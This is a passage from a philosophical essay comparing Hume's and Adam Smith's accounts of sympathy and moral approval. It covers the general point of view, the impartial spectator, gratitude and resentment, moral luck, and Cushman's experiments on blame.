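Hume raises two objections to his own theory. One is that we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, and more with friends than with strangers, but do not rate the virtues of those we sympathise with more any higher. We approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England. If sympathy varies and esteem does not, esteem seems unable to come from sympathy.

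Our feelings about people vary with their distance from us, but our judgements of their virtue stay steady. Hume replies that this is a problem for any theory on which approval is a feeling, because nobody can feel the same lively pleasure in the virtues of an ancient Greek as in those of a close friend. He argues that our judgements stay steady because we allow for distance. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we do not say it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we were nearer. Similarly, a diligent servant may inspire more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does, but the master does not call the servant the better man, since he knows that he would admire Brutus far more if he knew him equally well.

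We make this allowance by taking up what Hume calls a general point of view. We set aside our own interest and our closeness to the person, and sympathise with those who deal with him. Suppose a rival caterer loses the hospital contract. The winner's skill is a nuisance to him, but from the general point of view he has to consider what it does for the winner and for the people the winner works with and feeds. Hume says we do not blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake, because we know that some selfishness is part of human nature.

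According to Hume, people adopt this standpoint because they could not otherwise talk to one another. If everyone judged from his own position, people would constantly contradict each other, and themselves whenever their circumstances changed. The only interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person being judged and of the people connected with him, so these become the standard.

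Scholars disagree about what gives this standard its authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord thinks its authority comes from the practical conflicts it prevents, while Rachel Cohon thinks that judgements from this point of view are the most likely to be true. Philip Reed denies that Hume makes it the standard of virtue at all. Sayre-McCord's reading is closest to the reason Hume gives. Reed's is hard to reconcile with Hume's statement that these interests "are alone admitted in speculation as the standard of virtue and morality".

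The general point of view corrects for the spectator's position but gives her no new information about the agent. If I imagine myself close to Brutus, I learn nothing that the historians left out, and if they flattered him, everyone who reads them may agree on a false judgement. The people who deal with someone can also be wrong about him. Patients who benefit from the caterer's money may be grateful, and a spectator who sympathises with them will share their pleasure without learning why he gave the money.

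### Virtue in rags

The other objection concerns the good man in the dungeon, whom we still esteem although he can no longer help anyone. If approval comes from sympathy with the people a character benefits, we should not approve of the prisoner. In Hume's statement of the problem, a good character is valuable as a means to other people's happiness, and a means that never achieves its end seems to gain no value from it.

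Hume answers that the imagination responds to what a thing is fitted to do, as with the well-designed house that nobody will live in. A building that looks about to fall makes us uneasy even when we are certain it is solid. This unease differs from the fear we would feel under a wall we thought dangerous, but it is enough to make the building ugly to us. Similarly, a sentence that is hard to pronounce grates on us when we read it silently, because we imagine the discomfort of saying it. In the prisoner's case, the imagination follows a general rule that kind people usually make others happy.

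Hume admits that we feel more when virtue succeeds. A kind man with the means to help people gives the spectator a stronger pleasure than one who can do nothing, but we do not call him more virtuous. We know that a change of fortune could make anyone's kindness useless, so we try to separate fortune from character.

This answer stretches the idea of sympathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sympathy brings us only the feelings that people have, or that we believe they have, and nobody in the dungeon is enjoying the prisoner's kindness. The spectator has to share the pleasure others would have felt if the prisoner had been free. This is psychologically plausible, but nobody is communicating a feeling to her. Her approval rests on a general belief about what people like him do for others, and if that belief is wrong, she may admire or despise him for no good reason.

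### Whether the correction changes our feelings

Hume says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language when the sentiments are too stubborn to change. He thinks people seldom love what is far away and does them no good, and seldom forgive someone who stands in their way, however justly. They still say that reason requires them to be impartial. By "reason" here, Hume means a calm passion that comes from taking a distant view of things.

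Hume also says that when we blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed nearby the other day, we mean that we know "from reflection" that the old crime would arouse the same disapproval if it were equally close. A moral verdict can therefore be a belief about what we would feel rather than an expression of what we feel now. If the former patient was rude to the nurse on the ward, she may still sincerely call him generous without feeling any warmth towards him, because she knows how he would strike someone he had not insulted.

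This makes it harder to maintain that every moral judgement involves a feeling at the time. It does not show that judgements could do without feelings, since the nurse's belief is about feelings and she could not have formed it if nobody ever had them. Bohlin sees this as an advantage, because biased people can reason about morals without first reforming their emotions. The correction also affects more than our words, since Hume says that the interests we consider from the general point of view affect us more faintly than our own but still counterbalance them "even in practice".

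### Inference, contagion or imagination

Bohlin distinguishes three things that Hume might mean by sympathy. We might catch a feeling from someone's face, as people do when they smile back without thinking. We might imagine being in the other person's place and react to what we imagine. Or we might infer the feeling from its usual causes and effects, and our idea of it might then turn into the feeling itself. Which of these Hume means affects whether we can learn anything about a person's motive through sympathy.

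Hume's remarks about cheerful and angry faces suggest that sympathy works by contagion, and Baier points out that he even speaks of a "direct survey" of another's pleasure. *Sympathy and Reflection in Hume's Philosophy* (Kim, 2018) discusses a similar reading by Lorenzo Greco, who compares Hume with Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that we see grief in a face without inferring it. But contagion cannot fully explain sympathy as Hume describes it, because it extends to people who show no feeling. In an example Bohlin cites, Hume runs to help a man about to be trampled by horses, out of sympathy with pain the man has not yet felt.

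Bohlin prefers an account of sympathy based on imagination. If a spectator at a surgical operation imagines lying on the table, she feels afraid straight away, and she understands the patient's fear by feeling it. No idea has to turn into a passion, so Hume no longer needs the mysterious impression of the self. This would be a better theory in some respects, but Bohlin concedes that it is only latent in the *Treatise*, where the account Hume actually gives is inferential.

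Kim defends that account. He stresses that Hume says the change from idea to feeling may seem instantaneous but "proceeds from certain views and reflections", and that elsewhere Hume defines sympathy simply as the conversion of an idea into an impression. Sympathy therefore presupposes a belief about what the other person feels and cannot produce that belief. This reading fits the text best. It also means that the nurse learns nothing new about the donor's motive by coming to share his concern, because she had to form an opinion of his motive first. Contagion would not help her much either, since she could catch his good mood without knowing what had caused it. Sympathy could help her discover his motive only if imagination came before the belief and his mind were sufficiently like hers.

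Hume later dropped this mechanism. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he says we need not ask why we have fellow-feeling with others, because it is enough that experience shows we do. He writes more often there of "humanity", a general preference for people's happiness over their misery. He still holds that we approve of characters because we care about the people they affect, a claim that does not depend on how a feeling passes from one mind to another.

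## Smith on approving a motive by imagining oneself in the agent's place

For Hume, the nurse approves of the former patient mainly because she shares the pleasure of the people his kindness helps. Smith thought that she has to consider the former patient himself first. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, spectators imagine being in the agent's situation, compare their own feelings there with what the agent seems to feel, and approve if the two agree. Smith lists four sources of approval, with sympathy with the agent's motive first and usefulness last. He says that when we sympathise with the people who benefit from a quality, as Hume describes, we rely on the same principle as when we approve of a well-designed machine.

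### From the situation to a feeling

Smith begins with the premise that we can never sense what another person feels. If our brother is on the rack while we are comfortable, we can only imagine what we would feel in his place, and we can draw only on the impressions of our own senses to do so. What we then feel resembles his pain but is weaker, and it grows stronger the more vividly we imagine his position.

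Smith uses everyday examples to argue that we change places in imagination with the person we are watching. People pull back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on somebody else's. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and balances as he does. Some delicate people feel an itch in the same part of the body where a beggar has sores. These examples may show less than Smith thinks, since someone who jerks his leg away has hardly had time to imagine anything.

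Lord Kames, the judge who had sponsored Smith's early lectures in Edinburgh, thought we can pity a sufferer without imagining ourselves in his place. He held that the sufferer's screams and contortions move us directly, and that imagining ourselves in the same position would mostly make us glad to be safe. Smith admits that the thought of our own safety keeps intruding, but he thinks it weakens our sympathy without ending it. Smith also gives an example in which violent outward signs fail to move us as Kames's theory would suggest.

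Smith gives the example of a furious man whose provocation we do not know. His rage is more likely to turn us against him than against his enemies. We cannot imagine being in his situation because we do not know what it is, but we can see the situation of the people he is threatening, so we share their fear. If we then learn that they have just cheated his mother out of her house, we may share his anger instead, although his face and voice have not changed.

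Grief and joy seem to pass more directly than anger from one person to another, since a smile cheers us before we know the reason for it. Smith explains that these feelings give us a general idea that something good or bad has happened to the person, which affects us a little. Unlike anger, they also do not make us think of anyone with opposite interests. But even our sympathy with grief is slight until we know its cause, and we first ask what has happened. He concludes that sympathy comes less from seeing a passion than from seeing the situation that causes it.

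This gives the nurse a new way to judge the donors' motives. She cannot see the former patient's motive, but she can find out that he spent a month on the ward and ask herself how she would feel about the place afterwards. A person's situation is often easier to discover than his motive, but she can be misled if she doesn't know enough about it. If she does not know about the catering contract, she will imagine being a local businessman with nothing to gain, find that she would give out of goodwill, and suppose that the caterer did too. To deceive her, he has to hide his bid for the contract, which is harder than hiding a feeling because other people know about the bid.

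### Comparing the two feelings

According to Smith, approving of someone's feeling as suitable to its object is the same as noticing that we entirely sympathise with it. He compares this to approving of an opinion. If the arguments that convince you also convince me, I cannot help approving of your conviction. A man who laughs at the same joke as I do can hardly deny that my laughter is proper. If I roar with laughter while he only smiles, he disapproves, and the more our reactions differ, the more he disapproves.

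The comparison with opinions needs some care, because I can find a feeling reasonable without sharing it. Suppose a woman is weeping because a neighbour has told her that her son has drowned, and I know that the boy is safe. I think her grief entirely reasonable, but I do not grieve with her. Smith can deal with this case if the spectator imagines the situation the agent believes she is in. The spectator then has to know what the agent believes as well as what has happened to her.

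Smith uses "propriety" to mean the fit between a feeling and its cause. He distinguishes this from merit, which depends on the good or harm the feeling aims at, and complains that recent philosophers have studied the effects of our affections and neglected their causes. Suppose the former patient had spent only one night on the ward, with a sprained wrist, and then given the hospital everything he owned. The patients would benefit far more than they do from £1,000. The nurse would still find his gratitude out of proportion, because she feels nothing like it when she imagines a night in hospital with a sprained wrist.

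A self-interested motive can also be proper. The nurse can easily enter into the hopes of a caterer who has wages to pay, so she can approve of his wanting the contract, but she may be unable to go along with his wish to pass for a philanthropist. She can judge each motive by asking whether she would feel it in his position, so she does not have to put a figure on it, as she would with Hutcheson's formula.

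The comparison depends on a difference between Smith's idea of sympathy and Hume's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* calls Smith's account "projective". Hume's spectator feels a copy of what she thinks the agent feels, but Smith's gets her feeling from the situation, so it can differ from the agent's. The entry argues that this gap lets us say that some feelings suit a situation and others do not. This is an advantage of Smith's account, because if the nurse merely caught a man's anger, she would have nothing to compare it with.

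But the comparison also exposes a difficulty in Smith's opening premise that we can form no idea of what other people feel except by imagining what we would feel in the same situation. If this were the nurse's only source of information, she would always attribute to the donor what she felt on his behalf, so she would approve of everybody. To discover a disagreement, she needs independent evidence of what he feels.

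In Smith's own examples, the spectator has outward signs of what the person feels. One man laments his misfortunes loudly, and another laughs too long at a joke. The spectator has to interpret these signs, much as Hume says she does. She uses imagination to judge what it would be fitting to feel, and inference to judge what the person does feel. The signs of grief and laughter are plain enough for her to compare the two. A name on a donors' board doesn't show what the donor felt. The nurse can decide that concern for the patients would be a proper motive for someone who had spent a month among them, but she has to guess whether this donor had it.

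The person judging also uses her own standard. "I judge of your sight by my sight, of your ear by my ear," Smith writes, and he says the same of reason, resentment and love. He thinks there is no other way to judge them. A callous man will therefore find most people's grief excessive, and he will be right by his own standard.

Smith allows that other people can improve the measure by which we judge. We admire a critic or a mathematician who notices things we overlooked, and we let such a person lead our judgement. Someone who had been seriously ill could similarly show the nurse why a patient might feel so grateful. She would still have to come to feel that gratitude herself before she approved of it, and she might not meet anyone who could teach her for some time. Smith's fuller remedy is the impartial spectator, an informed and disinterested observer whose sympathy we can compare with our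 own.

### Approval without the feeling

Sometimes we approve of a feeling without sharing it. In Smith's example, a stranger passes us in the street looking deeply distressed, and somebody tells us that he has just heard of his father's death. We approve of his grief at once. Yet we may feel almost nothing for him, because we do not know him or his father, or because we are too busy to picture what he is going through.

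This looks like a counterexample to the claim that approving is the same as noticing that we sympathise. Smith replies that we know from experience how much sorrow such a loss normally causes, and that we would sincerely sympathise with the man if we took the time to consider his situation fully. Our approval rests on our awareness of this conditional sympathy. Similarly, a man in a solemn mood can tell that a joke is funny without laughing, because he recognises it as the kind that usually makes him laugh.

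This is a sensible account of how people behave. Nobody could stop to imagine the life of every mourner in the street, and general rules based on past sympathy correct for inattention much as Hume's general point of view corrects for distance. But Smith has changed what approval requires. He first said that the spectator notices an agreement between two feelings, but here she has only the stranger's feeling and a prediction about her own. Because the prediction is about sympathy, sympathy still ultimately explains her verdict, but she need not feel it when she judges.

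General rules also fit typical cases best. If the stranger hated his father and is weeping because he will now never get an apology, we have approved of a grief that he does not feel. We would find this out only by asking more about him, and the rule makes us less likely to ask. During a busy shift, the nurse may see a former patient's name on the board and approve of his gratitude without imagining anything, since gratitude is what former patients usually feel. She will usually be right, but she has judged him only as a typical former patient and has learned nothing about his own motive.

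### The agent's half of the work

Even a spectator who imagines the situation will feel less than the person in it. Smith says that the spectator imagines the change of place only for a moment and keeps remembering that she is not the sufferer. If she approved only of feelings as strong as her own, she would think nearly all strong grief and anger excessive. Smith therefore expects the sufferer to adjust too, by moderating his feelings to a level the spectator can share.

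Smith thinks the sufferer wants to do this work because people long for others to share their feelings. A man who has told a joke is mortified when he sees that nobody else is laughing. When we have read a poem so often that it no longer amuses us, we can still enjoy reading it to a friend who has never heard it. People in mourning cry harder when they tell someone about their loss, because telling it renews the grief, yet they feel better for it. Smith argues that our pleasure in shared feeling comes too quickly, and often on occasions too trivial, to result from a self-interested calculation that we have found an ally.

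The sufferer knows that the people around him feel less than he does. He therefore imagines how his situation looks to them, as they imagine how it looks to him, and he takes on some of their coolness, lowering his passion until they can go along with it. Smith observes that we calm down more in front of an acquaintance than in front of a friend, and more still in front of strangers, from whom we expect less sympathy. He insists that their company really composes us and that we are not just pretending to be calm.

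The spectator's feeling never becomes identical to the agent's. She knows that she has only imagined the change of place, which makes her feeling different in kind as well as weaker. Smith writes, "Though they will never be unisons, they may be concords". Two people sing in unison when they sing the same note, and in concord when they sing different notes that sound good together. Smith asks only for concord because it is all that people can achieve and all that society needs. Concord also has a practical advantage that he does not spell out here. If everyone around a bereaved man were as distraught as he was, no one would be calm enough to help him see his position more steadily.

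Smith says we judge conduct in very hard situations by two standards, complete propriety and how close most people come to it. A man in terrible pain may cry out more than any spectator can go along with, and still deserve applause because most people would have done worse. Smith bases the virtue of humanity on the spectator's effort to feel for others, and the virtue of self-command on the sufferer's effort to master his own passions. Each virtue requires doing this unusually well, whereas merely proper behaviour may take no effort, as when we eat because we are hungry.

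This admiration for self-command makes feelings harder to judge. Smith is disgusted by loud, demanding grief and reveres a silent sorrow that appears only in swollen eyes, a quivering lip and a certain coldness of manner. Without those signs, we could not tell a man who had mastered his grief, whom we would admire, from a man who felt none, whom we might well think heartless. As people get better at lowering their passions, a spectator has to rely more on what she knows of their situation and is less able to check whether they feel what she imagines.

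### Feelings the other person does not have

Because sympathy comes from the situation, a spectator can feel something on behalf of a person who does not feel it. Smith says that we blush for someone who behaves rudely in company although he is not embarrassed himself. He also gives three cases in which the other person could not have the feeling:

- A man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, and we pity him. We are imagining what we would feel if we were in his condition and could somehow still look at it with our present understanding.
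- A mother hears her sick baby moaning. She adds her own awareness of its helplessness and her fear of what the illness may lead to, whereas the baby, according to Smith, feels only the discomfort of the moment.
- We pity the dead for losing the sunlight and lying in a cold grave, as if we had lodged "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies".

Smith calls this "illusive sympathy". AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) treats it as a strength of the theory, because an account on which we catch feelings from other people could not explain it. That is fair, but Hume can explain some such cases, because his spectator can infer a passion from its usual cause. Smith's explanation is simpler because he doesn't assume that the spectator's feeling must come from the other person.

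However, illusive sympathy has a weakness as a way of finding out what others feel, the same one that Bohlin's Zen monk exposed in Hume's account. The mother cannot tell from her own distress that the baby does not share it. Smith knows that the baby is not afraid of the future only because he has considered what babies can understand. He is probably too confident when he says that a baby's present discomfort can never be great, since by his own premise he has no better access to it than the mother has.

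The examples also show that Smith's test for approval is incomplete. When we blush for the rude man and he does not, we disapprove of him for feeling no shame, but the terrified mother does not disapprove of her baby for feeling no terror. A difference in feeling counts against someone only if he is capable of the feeling he lacks, so a spectator has to know whether he is capable of it before she compares his feelings with her own.

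### In your place, or as you

So far, the nurse has imagined what she would feel in the donor's situation. She could also try to imagine being the donor, with his history and temperament. Smith's opening chapter mostly suggests that she keeps her own character, as when he says that we conceive what "we ourselves should feel in the like situation". Our pity for the man who has lost his reason makes sense only if we keep our own reason when we imagine being in his situation. But in the same chapter Smith says that we become "in some measure the same person" as the sufferer.

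Near the end of the book, Smith clearly chooses the more demanding version, in reply to people who think sympathy is selfish because it comes from imagining ourselves in trouble. He says that when he condoles with a man who has lost his only son, he asks what he would suffer if he really were that man, not what he would suffer if he himself had a son who died: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." His grief is therefore entirely on the other man's account. He adds that a man may sympathise with a woman in childbirth, though he cannot imagine suffering her pains in his own person and character.

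Smith did not need to go so far to answer the charge of selfishness, because how I arrive at a feeling does not determine whom it is about. I may work out how you feel from how I would probably react, and still be sorry for you rather than for myself.

The choice matters a great deal when the motive is unfamiliar. Suppose a third donor belongs to a religion that requires him to give away a tenth of his income, and the nurse has no religion. If she imagines herself in his circumstances but keeps her own convictions, she feels no duty to give. She may find his motive excessive, or she may replace it with one she understands, such as affection for the ward. Although she has a clear standard for judging him, she has misunderstood his motive.

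If the spectator imagines being the agent, including having his faith, she can feel why the gift matters to him. But she must already know what he believes and how deeply, and she cannot learn this by imagining it. She also risks losing her standard for judging him, because once she has taken on everything about him, she will feel whatever he feels and so approve. For example, a spectator who took on a miser's love of money would find his hoarding proper.

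As a compromise, the nurse could perhaps take on the donor's history and beliefs but leave out the feeling she wants to judge, and then ask whether that feeling would suit someone in his position. This works fairly well for the religious donor, because she can suppose that God has commanded the gift and ask how she would respond. It works badly for the miser, because if she leaves out his love of money, she has little left to explain the hoarding, and if she includes it, she has already excused him. Smith doesn't explain in either passage how much of a person's character belongs to his situation.

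Imagining being somebody else also gives us no new materials, because on Smith's view the imagination still copies only the impressions of our own senses. Whether the man beside the woman in labour imagines being himself or being her, he has to build his idea of her pain from his own pains, as Waldow suggested on Hume's behalf. Psychologists have since tested how accurately people imagine one another's minds. On Smith's principles, we should expect spectators to be least accurate about motives made up of feelings they have never had.

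### Hume's objection and Smith's reply

Hume read the book soon after it appeared and praised it warmly. On 28 July 1759, having heard that Smith was preparing a new edition, he wrote to him that he wished Smith had proved more fully that all kinds of sympathy are agreeable, which he called "the hinge of your system". He argued that a shared feeling is an image of the original, so it must be painful if the original is. But approval is always pleasant, so if it comes from sympathy, it is hard to see how we can approve of a painful feeling such as grief.

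Hume argued that not all sympathy is pleasant. A bad-tempered, sickly man who complains about everything depresses the whole company, presumably by sympathy. Philosophers have long found it difficult to explain why people enjoy the tears and grief of a tragedy, but this would be easy to explain if all sympathy were pleasant. In that case, he added, "An hospital would be a more entertaining place than a ball." He also pointed out that Smith had written elsewhere in the book that going along with grief is painful and that we do so reluctantly. Hume made an exception only for close friends, whose warmth can outweigh the pain of sharing each other's troubles.

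Smith replied in a footnote to the second edition (1761). He says that approval involves two things. One is the feeling that the spectator comes to share, which is painful or pleasant depending on the agent's original feeling. The other is the emotion she has when she observes that her feeling coincides with the agent's. Approval properly consists in this second emotion, which is always pleasant. In the second to fifth editions, he added that it may be pleasant to hear two sounds harmonise even if each is harsh on its own.

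Muller (2016), in *Sympathy for Whom?*, finds four objections in Hume's letter and argues that Smith's system can answer them all. Smith does answer the charge of inconsistency in his footnote. A nurse who shares a widow's grief can be sad for her and also feel some satisfaction that the grief is just what she would expect to feel herself. Her sadness is about the death and her satisfaction is about the agreement between their feelings, so she can feel both at once. Smith's system does not need all sympathy to be pleasant, and Hume was wrong to call this its hinge.

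Some evidence for the second feeling comes from cases in which we cannot sympathise. If sharing a person's misery only hurt us, we should be relieved when we cannot share it. Smith observes that we are instead annoyed by the person's complaints and call him weak. This also suggests how Smith could answer the case of the man who depresses the company. If the man complains more than his troubles seem to justify, his companions feel some of his gloom and also dislike being unable to share the rest. They do not approve of him, so his case is not a counterexample.

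The footnote is less successful in defending another of Smith's claims. In his chapter on the pleasure of mutual sympathy, Smith says that the pleasure of talking to someone with whom we can entirely sympathise seems to more than make up for the pain of sharing his sorrow. Hume's remark about the hospital answers this well. Most people who visit a sick friend are glad they went, but few would call the visit enjoyable, and a nurse may be exhausted by spending every day among people in pain, however proper she thinks their distress. Smith can give up this claim without damaging his theory of approval, which requires only that the agreement please us to some extent.

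His new definition also fits awkwardly with other things he says. We approve of the bereaved stranger's grief without sharing it, so there is no actual agreement to observe, and we should not feel the pleasant emotion. Perhaps the thought that we would agree with him pleases us faintly, but Smith does not say so. He also argues, against Hutcheson's theory of a moral sense, that approving of a tender feeling is quite unlike approving of a heroic one, because each approval takes its character from the feeling we share. If approval properly consists in pleasure at an agreement, the two approvals have something important in common. The best solution is probably to count both the shared feeling and the pleasure as parts of approval, so that the feeling explains how the two approvals differ and the pleasure explains how they are alike. But then approval can be partly painful, which Smith wanted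 to deny.

A smaller difficulty is that Smith refers in the footnote to a "perfect coincidence" between the two feelings, although he has already explained that they can never be unisons. His comparison with two sounds resolves this, because sounds in perfect harmony need not be the same. Unfortunately, he dropped the comparison from the sixth edition.

The pleasure of agreement is not always a sign of good judgement either. Two people who despise a harmless neighbour may greatly enjoy discovering that they agree. AdamSmithWorks makes the general point that approval is a psychological response, and that we can still ask whether its object deserves it. The nurse may also only seem to agree with the donor, since her approval, as with Hutcheson's moral sense, responds to her opinion of the donor's motive, which may be wrong.

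## Praise, blame and luck: why intentions alone are not punished

A spectator who imagines being in a donor's place can judge the propriety of his feeling, but that does not settle whether he deserves anything for acting on it. Smith uses "merit" for deserving reward and "demerit" for deserving punishment. He explains both by also considering the person whom the act helps or hurts.

### Gratitude and resentment

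Gratitude is the feeling that most directly prompts us to reward someone, and resentment is the one that most directly prompts us to punish. Smith distinguishes them from love and hatred. If we love a man, we are content to see him prosper, whoever brings it about, but if we are grateful to him, we feel in debt until we have helped him ourselves. If we hate a man, we may be pleased to hear that he died in an accident, yet horrified at the idea of causing his death. But if we resent a man for murdering our father, we are not satisfied if he dies of a fever or is executed for a different crime. We want to make him suffer for that murder ourselves.

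On this account, a person deserves reward when any impartial spectator would go along with somebody's gratitude towards him. Suppose the hospital spends the two donations on better beds, and a patient who now sleeps through the night is grateful to both donors. The nurse imagines being that patient and begins to share his gratitude, but she will fully share his gratitude to each donor only if she can also go along with that donor's motive. Smith therefore calls the sense of merit a "compounded sentiment", made up of a direct sympathy with the agent's motive and an indirect sympathy with the gratitude of the person he helps. The sense of demerit combines a direct antipathy to the agent's motive with an indirect sympathy with the sufferer's resentment.

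The indirect sympathy fails when the direct one is missing. In Smith's example, a man gives away an estate to someone merely because they share the same first name and surname. Although the gift makes the recipient rich, we think he owes only a small return, because when we imagine being him, we find that we could not much revere so foolish a benefactor. Smith's example for harm is a murderer on the scaffold. We may pity him, but if he resented his judge, we could not share the feeling, because we have already sided with the judge and cannot side with both at once.

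Smith later explains why a benefactor's motive matters so much to the recipient. Above all, we like a benefactor to value us as we value ourselves. A patient who learns about the catering contract will sleep just as well in the new bed, but he will know that the caterer was not thinking of him.

Smith's wording differs for benefits and harms. He says we have little sympathy with gratitude for a kindness done from a poor motive, but no sympathy at all with resentment of a harm done from a proper one. So the caterer still deserves some thanks, which seems right.

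On Smith's account, unlike Hume's, the nurse cannot fully sympathise with the patients until she has judged the caterer's motive, so a mistake about the motive distorts more of her judgement. If he fools her, she approves of a concern he does not have and shares in gratitude he has not earned.

A bad motive without harm does not produce demerit in the full sense either. Smith imagines a man who could easily help an old benefactor in need and refuses. Everyone condemns his selfishness, but he has done no positive harm, so nobody may punish him or force him to help. Smith thinks resentment is only for defence, and here there is nothing to defend against. Similarly, if a rich neighbour gives the hospital nothing because he despises sick people, the nurse can think as badly of him as she likes, but she cannot ask a magistrate to fine him.

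### The stone, the dog and the enemy

Smith sets out three conditions that anything must meet to be a complete object of gratitude or resentment:

1. It must have caused pleasure or pain.
2. It must be able to feel pleasure or pain itself.
3. It must have acted from a design, one that we approve of in the case of gratitude and disapprove of in the case of resentment.

A stone that hurts us meets only the condition of causing pain. We are angry with it for a moment, and a child will hit it, but we soon see that revenge is pointless because the stone cannot feel. We have a similar half-formed gratitude towards useful objects. Smith thinks we would find it unnatural for a sailor who escaped a shipwreck on a plank to use it for firewood.

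A dog that bites or an ox that gores can feel pain as well as cause it. When such an animal kills someone, people put it to death, and Smith thinks they do this partly to avenge the dead, not only for safety. But this does not fully satisfy their resentment, because the animal cannot understand why it is suffering. A resentful person chiefly wants the offender to know that he is suffering for what he did, to repent of it, and to see that his victim deserved better. The offender's apparent belief that he may sacrifice us to his convenience often enrages us more than the damage does.

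We can fairly resent only another person, and only if he acted from a design that we disapprove of. If we realise that he behaved properly and we would have done the same in his situation, we cannot fairly resent him, however much he has hurt us.

Smith's three conditions apply to anything that helps or hurts us, including machines, but some are easier to check than others. Anyone can see a bite or a bruise, but we have to infer or imagine the design behind it. According to Smith, pleasure or pain arouses our gratitude or resentment, and we can satisfy that passion only if its object can feel what we do in return. Design strengthens the passion and is necessary to satisfy it completely. An intention that comes to nothing will therefore arouse less feeling than it deserves, and an accident will arouse more.

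### A rule that everyone accepts and hardly anyone follows

Smith says we could praise or blame an action only for the agent's intention or affection, for the movement of his body, or for the results. By "intention or affection" he means both what the agent aims at and the motive behind it. The bodily movement cannot matter by itself, since a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots another man both pull a trigger. The actual results cannot matter either, because they depend on fortune, so we should praise or blame only the intention or affection. Smith claims that everybody accepts this rule when we state it in general terms, but that hardly anybody's feelings follow it in a particular case. He calls this the irregularity of our sentiments.

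Smith first considers intentions that fail. He reports that the laws of scarcely any country punished a man with death for firing a pistol at his enemy and missing, as they would have if he had killed. Because the man has already fired, Smith argues, he cannot be excused on the grounds that people often plan crimes they could not bring themselves to carry out, and that a plan therefore shows less wickedness than a deed. His real demerit is the same as a murderer's, but our relief at the victim's escape softens our anger, whereas grief would have sharpened it. The law treated theft in the same way. A thief caught with his hand in a neighbour's pocket suffered only disgrace, but if he had had time to take a handkerchief, he would have been put to death.

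People also get less credit for good intentions when they fail. If a friend asks a minister to give us a job and the minister refuses, we say that we are as obliged to our friend as if he had succeeded. Smith thinks this is mostly politeness, and that even the most generous person feels a little more for a friend who succeeds. If the former patient's cheque had been lost in the post, the nurse might have thought well of him, but his name would not be on the board.

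Luck can also increase demerit. Suppose a man throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning anyone or caring where it lands. If it hits nobody, Smith thinks he deserves some punishment for his contempt for other people's safety. If it kills a passer-by, the old law of Scotland allowed a court to execute him, which Smith calls excessively severe but not wholly at odds with our natural feelings. Yet people would be appalled if a court hanged a man for throwing a stone that hurt nobody, although he had been just as careless.

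Smith distinguishes three degrees of negligence, and in each of them an accident makes the verdict harsher.

| Degree of negligence | If nobody is hurt | If somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt for other people's safety, as with the stone | Some punishment | Often the same punishment as for intended harm |
| Too little care, though the person is as careless of himself as of others | Some blame but no punishment | He must pay compensation |
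| Lack of extreme caution, as when a rider cannot control a frightened horse | No blame, since more caution would seem timid | He must often pay compensation |

The rider is the most revealing of these examples because the accident changes how prudent we think he was, as well as how angry we are. Once his horse has knocked somebody down, we say he should never have ridden such an animal. If he had refused to ride it, and there had been no accident, we would have thought him a coward.

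This example is hard to reconcile with what Smith says about demerit. He said earlier that if the agent's motives were proper, we can have no sympathy at all with the sufferer's resentment. There was nothing wrong with the rider's motives, yet Smith now says that even the impartial spectator feels some indulgence towards unjust resentment. Perhaps the earlier rule concerns full demerit, and pain alone can produce only what he calls "a shadow of demerit". But then the sight of someone's pain affects the spectator's verdict without any judgement of the motive, so a harsh verdict does not always show that the spectator has found a bad motive.

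### Nagel and Williams on moral luck

Philosophers now call this problem moral luck, after a pair of 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Both papers discuss drivers who kill a child. Nagel's driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. We blame him far more than an equally careless driver who hits no one, although we also believe that people are responsible only for what they can control. Nagel thinks we cannot simply give up either attitude. If we excused people for everything that depends on luck, we would have to excuse them for their circumstances and temperaments too, and almost nothing would be left to judge.

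Williams is more interested in the driver's own feelings. Even if the driver was not at fault, he will feel a special regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the accident off. Smith had described a similar case, in which someone who kills another person without negligence feels "piacular, though not guilty". The word comes from ancient religion, in which a man who stepped on consecrated ground, even unknowingly, had to make atonement. The man in Smith's example will try to make amends to the dead person's family for the rest of his life. Smith calls the feeling a fallacious sense of guilt, but Williams thinks that a person who feels it need not be mistaken.

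### Experiments on results and states of mind

Smith, Nagel and Williams all appeal to what people generally feel, which psychologists have since measured. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, wrote a set of stories about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The stories vary in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes that the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the metal burns her partner or her partner happens to let go in time. This gives eight versions, and Cushman wrote similar sets for seven other situations. Each volunteer read eight stories and answered one kind of question about them on a seven-point scale, with 160 people answering each kind. The table gives the percentage of the variation in the average answers that each factor explained.

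| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should she be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

When people judged whether an act was wrong, they came close to following the rule that Smith said everybody accepts, but they departed from it when they judged blame and punishment. Beliefs mattered more than desires for every question. A woman who carries on although she expects to burn her partner shows a lack of concern, which the sentimentalists counted as a fault in the affections, as Shaftesbury did with the son who cares nothing for his father's safety. The greater weight given to beliefs is therefore less awkward than it may seem for a theory that we chiefly judge motives.

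Cushman also found something that Smith's theory does not obviously predict. In another experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but her partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. People assigned Jenny less blame and punishment than when nobody was hurt. Cushman explains this by two mental processes, one for identifying who caused a harm and one for assessing what the agent had in mind. When the harm has another cause, the first process leads people to judge that Jenny did not cause it, which partly offsets the blame for her intentions. When there is no harm, the first process is not triggered, so that blame is not reduced.

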